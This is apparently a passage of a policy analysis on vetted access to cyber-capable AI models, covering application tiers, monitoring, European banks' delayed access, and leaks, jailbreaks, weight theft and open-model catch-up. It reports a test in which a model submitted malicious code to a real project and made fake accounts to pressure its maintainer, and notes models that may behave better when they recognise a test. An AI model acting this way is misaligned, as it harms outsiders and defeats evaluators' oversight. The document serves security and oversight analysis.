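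Google publishes much less about how it decides. Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team, and Google promises to answer those who meet its criteria "as soon as we can". It doesn't list the evidence it accepts, give a target response time or explain how to reapply. An organisation that Google turns down can still use CodeMender with Google's public models, as any Google Cloud customer can.

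### Getting results without the model

Results-only access keeps a user from rewording a request until the model does something harmful. In Claude Security, the code scanner described earlier, the customer can use Mythos 5 only for the scan. For help installing a fix, the customer uses whatever models it already has, and a person has to approve each patch.

Anthropic is also working with security suppliers to put Mythos 5 into their products. A patching tool, for example, could run the model in the background and show the user only the patches. The supplier and Anthropic both check that the model keeps to its task. Suppliers can apply for two arrangements under the Cyber Verification Program. In a managed service, the supplier's staff use the model and check what they send to the customer. In a "constrained product", the customer uses software that runs the model for a fixed defensive purpose.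 Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI bans approved users from passing Daybreak access on to customers, but it makes exceptions for partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can build the models into products and services.

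Results-only access still carries some risk, because a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to an attacker even without exploits. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership. A malicious customer could copy a widely used open-source program into its own account and scan it. The customer would still have to use another model to write the exploits, and Anthropic would have a record of the scan. The size of the risk depends on how good freely available models are at writing exploits.

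### Three applicants

Suppose that a hospital in Belgium with a six-person security team, a four-person testing firm and a freelance researcher all apply in early December.

**The hospital** has the easiest start because it needs only Defense Access for defensive work, and Anthropic's published rules for this tier don't mention nationality. An account owner or administrator verifies the hospital through Persona, describes the team's work and attests to the security controls. If Anthropic meets its target, the team could be using Mythos 5.2 within about two days to analyse malware or check which reported flaws are real. The hospital should avoid a Team plan, which gives every user on the account access and doesn't let the hospital limit it to the security staff.

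Data retention may be a bigger obstacle than vetting. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, and longer if it is investigating misuse or the law requires it. Logs from a break-in at a hospital can contain patients' names. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention, but it notifies those that are eligible, so the hospital can't count on getting an exemption. Without one, the hospital can't currently join the programme if it buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. If it buys Claude another way, it would have to strip patient data from anything it sends.

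If the hospital wants to test its own network by attacking it, it needs Red Team Access. It would have to name its testing team and prove the team's skill. As a critical infrastructure operator, it could cite a legal security duty as evidence of its security programme, and its duties under the NIS2 Directive might count. It would also have to provide its listing in a sector registry. Anthropic doesn't say which European registries it accepts, so a hospital in a country that publishes no such list would have to ask Anthropic. Most hospitals this size hire outside testers, and in that case Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply.

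The hospital could probably get Blue from OpenAI, which would mean fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol. Google treats healthcare as a priority, but the hospital would first have to be a Google Cloud customer. Claude Security would be of limited help, because it scans code the customer owns and hospitals buy most of their software. The hospital would benefit more if its suppliers scanned their own code.

**The testing firm** registered 14 months ago and has no accreditation or CVE credit, so it applies to Anthropic as a smaller firm. Two of its testers are certified, its public website describes its services, and it can supply a redacted report. It meets the written criteria, but it would have failed three months earlier because it was less than a year old. It would also fail if its testers worked on their own laptops, because the organisation has to control the devices.

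But Red Team approval covers only independent research and tests of the firm's own systems, and the firm's business is testing clients' systems. For that it needs a second approval, probably as a managed service, and it can apply only after it gets the first. The two reviews take about three weeks if Anthropic meets its target times, but the Red Team queue is already running late. Once approved for client work, the firm could test the Belgian hospital's systems and hand over a finished report, but it couldn't let the hospital's staff use the model or see its raw output. To offer a different service, it would have to apply again.

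OpenAI's rules make access harder for the firm. Customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which seems to cover penetration testing, but OpenAI's definition of internal use excludes "externally offered security services". It refers companies with customer-facing work to the Daybreak Partner Program. The partners Axios names are all large companies, and it is unclear if OpenAI would accept a firm with four employees. Google requires partners to keep access within internal teams, so the firm would have to ask whether client work is allowed.

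**The researcher** can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access. Applicants need a passport or other physical ID and any paid plan, and may also need to take a selfie. Approval covers bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and other independent research that the researcher reports responsibly. Mythos costs extra on the cheapest paid plan.

The main obstacle comes after approval. Defense Access allows "validation" of vulnerabilities, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. The researcher often needs a small working exploit to convince a software maker that a bug is real. Anthropic's published rules don't say where validation ends and exploit development begins, so the researcher will learn the limit only when a filter blocks their work.

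OpenAI would give the researcher Blue at most, and only if they had bought a security key and Daybreak was available in their country. Google's description of its programme mentions only organisations. The researcher could set up a company and earn a CVE credit in its name, which would meet Anthropic's evidence rule for testing firms. But the company would need all the Red Team security controls, including background checks, and Anthropic could still refuse it.

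Much of this depends on judgement. Besides identity and intended use, OpenAI weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a big security vendor can show more easily than a hospital, but it doesn't publish how much weight this gets. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in an industry where companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. The four-person firm and an accredited competitor may be equally good at testing, but the competitor needs only one document to qualify and could be working for clients weeks earlier.

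### Refusal, suspension and reapplying

An organisation that Anthropic refuses keeps access to the public models and any lower tier it qualified for, and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after sending it, so someone who notices a mistake may have to wait for a refusal and then another week to reapply.

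Anthropic has a help form for people who fail the identity check and an appeal form for banned accounts. Its programme rules don't describe a way to appeal a tier decision. They also don't require Anthropic to explain a refusal, so a rejected applicant may have to guess what was missing before trying again.

OpenAI is more explicit about the lack of recourse. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and only some applicants get another attempt. Individuals who turn off Advanced Account Security or remove their last approved key can lose access. To regain it, they have to repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of success.

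Some users have lost access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue from the individual accounts affected, and apologised. Those users had to reapply under the current rules. In its public notice, OpenAI didn't give the number of accounts or explain whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

Both companies can cut off an approved customer quickly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The contract terms that OpenAI published with its application form go further by letting it suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety, security or its business. Neither set of rules includes a notice period or a deadline for reviewing a suspension.

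This could matter most during an attack. A hospital fighting ransomware might upload the attackers' malware and ask how it spreads, and a filter could misclassify this as an attempt to improve the malware. If the company then suspended the account, the hospital would lose the model while still under attack. The company has a good reason to suspend accounts without notice, because a real attacker could do a lot of damage during a notice period. But it could still promise to review suspensions of verified hospitals within hours.

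### Which conditions can the companies check?

The companies can most easily enforce rules built into their own products. Claude Console counts users and won't activate a workspace until its settings meet the tier's requirements. OpenAI can reject requests for GPT-6 Cyber that come from an unlisted internet address. Anthropic also asks for links to public registries and certification directories because it can check them independently. It usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

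These checks establish that a person or company exists and has certain qualifications. They are weaker evidence of honesty, because a criminal can have a valid passport and an intelligence service can register a company and wait a year.

Other conditions rest on the applicant's own statement. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they run background checks, control their devices and restrict outgoing traffic, but it can't see whether they do. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest to phishing-resistant logins, while individuals had to turn on a setting it could check. Under OpenAI's contract, though, giving misleading information is a serious breach, and the customer has to cover other people's claims if anyone misuses its access, without the usual cap on its liability. These terms are likely to deter a shell company with no assets less than a bank, because the shell company has much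 less to lose.

Permission to attack the target is the most important condition for preventing harm and one of the hardest to check. In OpenAI's May example, the user gave the model a web address and asked it to run the exploit there. The request contained no evidence that the user was allowed to do this. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that they get approval for every test, but its published rules don't require them to submit each approval. Anthropic could ask users to prove that they control the target by placing a code on it, as companies that issue website certificates do. That would slow down honest testers and wouldn't work for every device, but it would stop many attacks on strangers' systems.

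Without such a check, the companies depend on monitoring requests and answers for signs of misuse. A pattern often reveals more than any single message. One request to test a login page is normal for a penetration tester, but requests to test the login pages of forty unrelated companies in one night would be hard to explain. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly argues for looking across conversations, because attackers may probe the safeguards repeatedly, spread their work over several accounts or disguise it as research.

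Detecting such patterns requires someone to keep the data. Anthropic keeps it itself by default, and people can review what its automated systems flag. A reviewer who reads the whole exchange may be able to tell whether a user is analysing malware or writing it. The drawback, as with ENISA's use of the model, is that Anthropic then holds details of its users' unfixed security flaws.

OpenAI has tried to avoid this with a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The customer's data stays on computers the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated software looks for patterns across conversations and reports only the type and severity of possible misuse to OpenAI, whose staff can't read the conversations.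 A wrongly flagged customer can share them to clear its name, but a customer that is misusing the model won't, so OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut off its access based on the alert alone.

Anthropic plans a similar arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-industry security group spent months working with the company to settle who holds the data and the keys, what data automated review can access, and when a person may look at it. In early December the system was not yet generally available, so most members of the Cyber Verification Program still had to let Anthropic keep their data.

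Anthropic and OpenAI monitor only what users do through their models. An approved user's request for an exploit against a test server may look legitimate. If the model provides the exploit, the user can copy it to another computer and run it against a real company without either developer seeing the attack.

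## What do defenders lose when access comes late?

An organisation loses most from late access when it maintains its own software, has staff who can fix what a restricted model finds, and can't finish the fixes before attackers get a similar model. It loses much less where software is shared, because a patch for Firefox or Linux protects users in Europe as well as the United States, provided they install it. Most European organisations use both kinds of software. A bank may run Linux servers along with payment software that only its staff and suppliers have seen.

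### What the early users found

By 22 May, about six weeks after launch, the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, according to Anthropic. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

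The total of 10,000 is hard to assess, because Anthropic hasn't explained how each partner checked its findings or how many flaws each partner fixed. The company published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by late May. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were high or critical. If the partners' total also rests on the model's own ratings, and the model was wrong equally often, the partners would still have found about 6,000 high or critical flaws in six weeks.

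Software maintainers have rated fewer findings as severe than Claude has. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger.

Firefox offers better evidence because Mozilla owns the code and published a breakdown of the bugs. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found by the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed a total of 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. To filter out false alarms, Mozilla's system had the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug.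 More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

A high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could have taken over the browser with that bug alone. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine bugs. Mozilla bases its ratings on signs such as memory errors and generally doesn't build exploits to check whether a bug can be exploited.

### Why fixing became the slow part

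Before anyone can fix a reported flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that no fix exists already and write to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. AI can help with most of these steps, but people still do much of the checking. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its open-source work up to 2 November, covering all its models and all levels of severity:

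| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported. In May they had patched 75 of 530 severe bugs, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure. Both patches and reports then increased. These counts are approximate because some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it. Garrity also found that an earlier version of Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202.

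Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a severe bug, and some of them asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly. Companies can be overwhelmed too. ENISA (2026) describes an organisation that recorded about 80 catalogued flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, it recorded about 500 a day.

One more organisation searching for flaws in widely used open-source code adds little, because it will often find bugs that someone else has already found. Some of Anthropic's totals fell in November, partly because many of its reports duplicated one another, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A European company that wants to make such software safer would probably do more good by lending the maintainers an engineer.

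The bottleneck is a much weaker reason to deny access to organisations with their own code and engineers. In three weeks this spring, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks this went faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. A company that fixes its own code doesn't add to anyone else's backlog of fixes, and nobody else is likely to search that code for vulnerabilities.

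### Shared software and private code

Europeans have benefited from the American head start even without access to the model. The flaws Anthropic has published include some in Linux, the PostgreSQL database and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Another flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user's device. The search also covered software that originated in Europe, such as TYPO3, a website system popular in Germany, and libyang, from the Czech academic network CESNET.

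But attackers can learn from those patches too, within hours according to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system. When American companies release many more patches, European users have to install more of them in less time. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) says banks can either install a patch quickly and risk an outage or test it first and stay exposed. In July 2024, a failure in CrowdStrike's widely used software caused estimated losses of over $5 billion for the Fortune 500 companies alone. Access to Mythos would help a bank with some of this testing, but the bank would still need staff and time to install the patches.

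The Europeans who lose most from late access are those whose software nobody else will check:

- Banks and the operators of payment and settlement systems have large amounts of code written in-house or for them alone.
- Public bodies, hospitals, railways and power grids often rely on systems built for one country's laws or equipment. Tax software is an obvious example.
- Small manufacturers write the software inside their own products.

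ENISA points to another kind of flaw, in how an organisation configures and connects its systems. For instance, one wrong setting could let an intruder get from a hospital's visitor wifi to its patient records, even if every product on the network is fully patched. An American supplier won't find this kind of flaw by scanning its own code.

Old software is a harder case because finding another hole in a product won't produce a patch if its supplier has stopped supporting it. The owner can isolate or replace the system, and usually already has good reason to do so.

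### What have European banks lost?

By mid-May, large American banks with early access to Mythos were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). Anthropic says the model also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Eurozone banks still had no access to Mythos on 8 July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026), although OpenAI had given BBVA and other companies access to its own security model in May.

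Big British banks were in much the same position, even though Britain's AI institute had early access. A government adviser told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, that the few banks in Britain with access to Mythos were mainly the local operations of American lenders.

Banks can do much of the necessary work without Anthropic's Mythos. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, therefore overstated the problem when it warned that European banks would be defenceless against a new level of attack without access, as reported in it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, wanted European governments to press Anthropic or Washington for access. The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, took a more practical view. Frank Elderson, the vice chair of its supervisory arm, said in May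 that lack of access "is not an excuse for inaction" and made it even more important for banks to act.

On 7 July, the ECB wrote to bank chief executives, telling them to list their systems, protect those that face the internet, prepare to install many more patches, and replace or shield outdated technology (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). None of this requires a restricted model. Mythos would help most with finding flaws in software that banks have developed themselves.

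Banks were already short of staff time for repairs. AFME, a trade body for European banks, asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks because they occupied the specialists who were needed to make those repairs. The ECB agreed to postpone its annual IT questionnaire from September to February and to consider other changes case by case. Banks have an interest in asking for fewer inspections, but the ECB's response suggests it took the shortage seriously. CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* reports that the ECB's then vice president, Luis de Guindos, had concluded in late May that eurozone banks were broadly unprepared and needed to spend more on defence and timely patching. An unprepared bank could have received Mythos in April and still had hundreds of findings to fix in the autumn.

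Banks are connected and often share suppliers, so a successful attack on a weak bank can cause trouble for strong ones. For this reason, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) calls for "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and its member states. It adds that limiting access to certain types of institution or selected countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance. If the Board is right, giving access only to a few large banks in a few countries would leave much of the risk in place.

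These are all warnings about what could happen. There seems to be no public evidence linking a successful attack on a European bank to the bank's lack of access to Mythos. Such a link would be hard to prove, because investigators would have to show that the model would have found the flaw in time.

### An illustration: when does a five-month delay matter?

Suppose a developer admits one operator to its programme on 1 April and another on 1 September. Each needs four months to scan its own code and patch what it finds. Attackers get a similar model on 1 December. The first operator finishes on 1 August, four months before that. The second finishes on 1 January, a month too late, and during that month attackers can look for the flaws it hasn't fixed.

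These dates are invented, though December is at the early end of the range Anthropic gave in June for when other companies would have models like Mythos. The table shows what happens if the work takes more or less time, or if attackers get the capability at another time. The last column shows the extra time the September operator is exposed.

| Time needed | Attackers ready | Admitted in April | Admitted in September | Cost of the delay |
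|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 December | 4 months early | 1 month late | 1 month |
| 2 months | 1 December | 6 months early | 1 month early | None |
| 10 months | 1 December | 2 months late | 7 months late | 5 months |
| 4 months | 1 June | 2 months late | 7 months late | 5 months |
| 4 months | 1 March | 7 months early | 2 months early | None |

If attackers are ready in December, the delay does no harm to an operator that can finish its work within three months. If the work takes between three and eight months, each month beyond the third adds a month of exposure. If it takes more than eight months, even the operator admitted in April finishes late, and the one admitted later is exposed for five months longer. Slow organisations therefore have the most to lose from late access, provided that they are waiting for the model and not for something else.

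That condition often fails. A bank that needs ten months to replace a 30-year-old accounts system can start in April without any AI model, so its admission date makes little difference. An earlier start would help a good deal if the bank needs those months to search millions of lines of its own code.

The table also treats all patching as happening on the last day. In practice an operator would fix its worst flaws first, so being a month late might leave only minor ones open. But it could also leave serious ones open, because the flaws that take longest to fix may be in the systems the operator most needs to keep running.

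### Could defenders have used other models?

Anthropic's public models were already finding serious flaws before Mythos Preview. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox within two weeks, and more than 500 previously unknown flaws across open-source projects. Mozilla's monthly security fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 by February and March. ENISA, citing AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, accepts that existing models can give comparable results when security experts use them.

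By a rough estimate from Mozilla's figures, Mythos accounted for nearly three-quarters of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April. It found the 271 fixed in Firefox 150 and about 37 others. Mozilla found the remaining 115 or so in other ways or heard about them from outsiders, and that is still about four times the usual monthly number for 2025. Without Mythos, Mozilla would have lost less than three-quarters of April's fixes, because it would have kept running other models on the same code and found some of the same bugs. Mozilla also credits its own improved methods for the rise, so the jump from 22 bugs to 271 doesn't measure the difference between the two models.

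The reply is therefore partly right. A European bank with a good security team could have found many of its flaws in April with a model that anyone could buy, and waiting would have been unwise. But the bank would probably have missed some flaws that Mythos could find, and it would have had more trouble showing which ones an attacker could use, since the gap between the models was widest in building exploits.

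Using a public model while waiting also shortens the work later. Mozilla built its system for finding, sorting and fixing bugs around Opus 4.6, and then found it "trivial" to swap in another model. In the illustration, the September operator would finish before December if it did the same over the summer and cut its remaining work from four months to under three. From August, Anthropic's Enterprise customers also lost less by waiting, because Claude Security scanned with Mythos 5.

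### Smaller firms

ENISA worries more about small firms' lack of money and skills than about when they get access. It expects larger organisations to speed up patching sooner, because small ones lack staff, expertise and often any focus on security. The organisations it consulted thought small and medium-sized firms might need guidance and access to the latest models. ENISA also sees a risk that small manufacturers won't be able to afford product testing with the new models. Belgium's cybersecurity centre, which ENISA quotes, considers the EU particularly sensitive to disruption because it has so many small firms in closely connected supply chains.

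Small firms don't all need the same help. A dental practice that buys all its software would gain almost nothing from Mythos. It needs suppliers that release patches quickly and a system that installs them automatically. ENISA thinks these pressures may push more such firms towards cloud services, where the provider does much of the patching.

A 20-person company that makes heat pump controllers, by contrast, writes its own code, its products may be in thousands of homes, and no large American company is likely to search that code for flaws. Early access could be very useful to it. But if the model found 200 possible flaws, the company's three programmers would have to check and fix them on top of their ordinary work. The ESRB notes that some security costs are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on small institutions. ENISA recommends shifting resources from finding vulnerabilities to deciding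 which ones matter and fixing them. For a company like this, that would mean paying for engineers as well as the model.

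## Does restricted access keep the capability from attackers?

Restriction appears to have kept Mythos-level hacking ability from most attackers for about seven months, although a private online group was using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Then in November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model that anyone can download and that matches Mythos 5 in UK AISI's latest tests of attacks on simulated company networks. Nobody has shown how many attacks, if any, the restriction prevented in those seven months.

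An attacker can get the capability by using the restricted model without permission, misusing or stealing an approved account, jailbreaking the public version, stealing the model itself, or getting a similar model from another developer. Only one of these has to work. Anthropic can close an account or fix a filter, but it can't recall a stolen copy or stop people from using someone else's model.

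### Unauthorised use in April

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since it launched on 7 April. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

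The group reached the model without having to defeat any advanced security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It does not appear to have published the outcome. The unnamed person told Bloomberg that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work. That may be true, but anyone close to the group had an obvious reason to say so.

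Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA did, the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks. The group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch, so either nobody had noticed or nobody had managed to revoke it. Anthropic's careful choice of partners did not protect it from a contractor at one of its suppliers.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. Intelligence services have far more skill and motivation than a group of hobbyists, but Lindner was guessing and offered no evidence that one had used Mythos. The lack of public evidence isn't very reassuring, because a spy agency with access would try to keep it secret.

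### Approved accounts

Lindner also thought that thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 or so companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. A rough calculation supports this, because the risk grows as a programme admits more defenders, even if it vets each one equally well. Suppose each user has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of a login. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 39% with 5,000 users and about 86% with 20,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that users are independent of one another.

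A stolen login does much less damage than a stolen model because the login is useful only until the developer notices the theft. The account rules described earlier, such as replacing API keys every week, shorten that period. No public report appears to describe an approved customer deliberately using a Mythos model to attack someone. The Washington Examiner's claim in June that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos remains unexplained.

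Vetting users also doesn't control what the model itself does. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute describes the incident in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, and says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.

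A government testing institute is among the most trustworthy users Anthropic could have, so stricter identity checks would not have helped. Limits on what the model can access would have been more useful, but Anthropic mostly takes its customers' word that they have set them. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also identified it as a test more often, so they may behave worse in situations they treat as real.

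### Jailbreaks of the public version

Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, relies on filters to block dangerous uses. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level skills, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It launched Fable 5 a week later. The new filters may have been nearly ready when Anthropic wrote this, but there was very little time to test them in public.

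The safeguards have held up fairly well in the tests described earlier, and the jailbreak behind the June export-control order was narrow. But most of this evidence comes from testers working with the developers, and it can't show what a criminal group has found and kept to itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date", but being stronger than OpenAI's earlier safeguards does not establish how long they would hold against a determined attacker.

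A narrow jailbreak is of limited use for a long attack. An attacker who wants a model to break into a network from start to finish needs the jailbreak to keep working through dozens of steps, and the filters can block any of them. But an attacker who has already found a flaw may need help only with the exploit. The developer can also fix a jailbreak for every user at once, because the model runs on the developer's servers.

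Attackers will bother to jailbreak filtered models only while those models are much better than the unfiltered ones. Jailbreaking Fable 5 was therefore more attractive in June than in December, when a downloadable model could do some of the same work without refusing.

### Theft and copying

The most serious failure would be theft of the model's weights. A thief could then run the model without monitoring, train away its refusals, and pass copies to others. No public report appears to show that anyone has stolen the weights of a Mythos model. Before the launch, Anthropic mistakenly left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, but the database did not expose the model itself.

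A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, or training on its answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, was much weaker than the leading American models at building exploits. The Decoder suggested that this weakness fits the allegations that Chinese developers distil American models. If that is right, filters and restricted access may also protect a capability by keeping answers about writing exploits out of rivals' training data. The theory is hard to test from outside, and Moonshot's next model caught up considerably within a few months.

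### How quickly did rivals catch up?

UK AISI has compared models on two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises; no model could solve any of them before April 2025. The second kind of test uses simulated networks, including the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview first completed in three of ten attempts.

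AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. Every earlier model had failed on that network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. By then OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, with filters.

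This explains some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was special. Epoch AI notes that people who thought GPT-5.5 was equally good were often looking at results for the early version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models. Project Glasswing's partners had the stronger version from April. Epoch AI estimates that this version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, so OpenAI was roughly four months behind. Both estimates are uncertain by several months.

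The institute also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did much better than that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. Restricting the leading model for a few months can therefore deny attackers substantial capability, but at the same pace of progress they soon have access to models as capable as the restricted one.

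By the summer, four publicly released models with private weights had completed the 32-step network, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. Developers of rival American models were therefore already relying on filters instead of restricted access.

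### Could small open models already find the same flaws?

Within weeks of the launch, some critics argued that attackers already had most of what Anthropic was withholding. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites two studies in which small open models reproduced much of the analysis Anthropic had published. The better known study, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Mythos Preview's most prominent finds. All eight detected the flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small open model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug.

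The main weakness of the test is that AISLE had picked out the relevant code in advance. Readers in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that this is easier than finding the flaw in a whole codebase. They also pointed to the false alarms. The models recognised the flaw in all 18 trials with vulnerable code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 trials with code that no longer had it.

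That error rate would be a serious problem in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions will raise about 6,670 alarms, and only one in 667 will be real. The rate on ordinary code might be lower, because recently repaired code looks much like the flawed version, but someone would still have to check a very large number of alarms.

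*Needles and haystacks*, by another security company, Semgrep, describes a harder test in which five models were given a whole file and had eight attempts each to find the vulnerability. No model gave a completely correct answer for the OpenBSD bug. The open model Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function in all eight attempts but only once as its main finding. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, which had a thousand runs at OpenBSD and could run the program to check its guesses, so the results are not directly comparable.

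AISLE's results do support the narrower claim that a skilled team can find serious bugs by building good software around ordinary models. Its system has been finding flaws in real software since mid-2025, including 15 catalogued flaws in OpenSSL. In a later post, AISLE argues that this defensive capability "was, fortunately, never locked inside Mythos in the first place". AISLE has a product to sell, but others can check its credits in public security advisories. A skilled criminal team could also find serious bugs this way.

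But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is good at building exploits, which show whether a suspected flaw is real. AISLE's detection test didn't measure the ability to build exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did little to stop experts from finding flaws, but it probably did more to stop non-experts from turning them into attacks.

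### How close are downloadable models?

A downloadable model matters more for misuse than a rival's hosted one, because its developer can't monitor it or withdraw it. Before the summer of 2026, UK AISI had found such models six to ten months behind the leaders through most of 2025. It measured the gap again in July, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and once more in December. Its results look like this:

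| Downloadable model | Comparable private model | Gap between release dates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, on short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, on network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, on network attacks | About 4 months (5 until Moonshot published the weights) |

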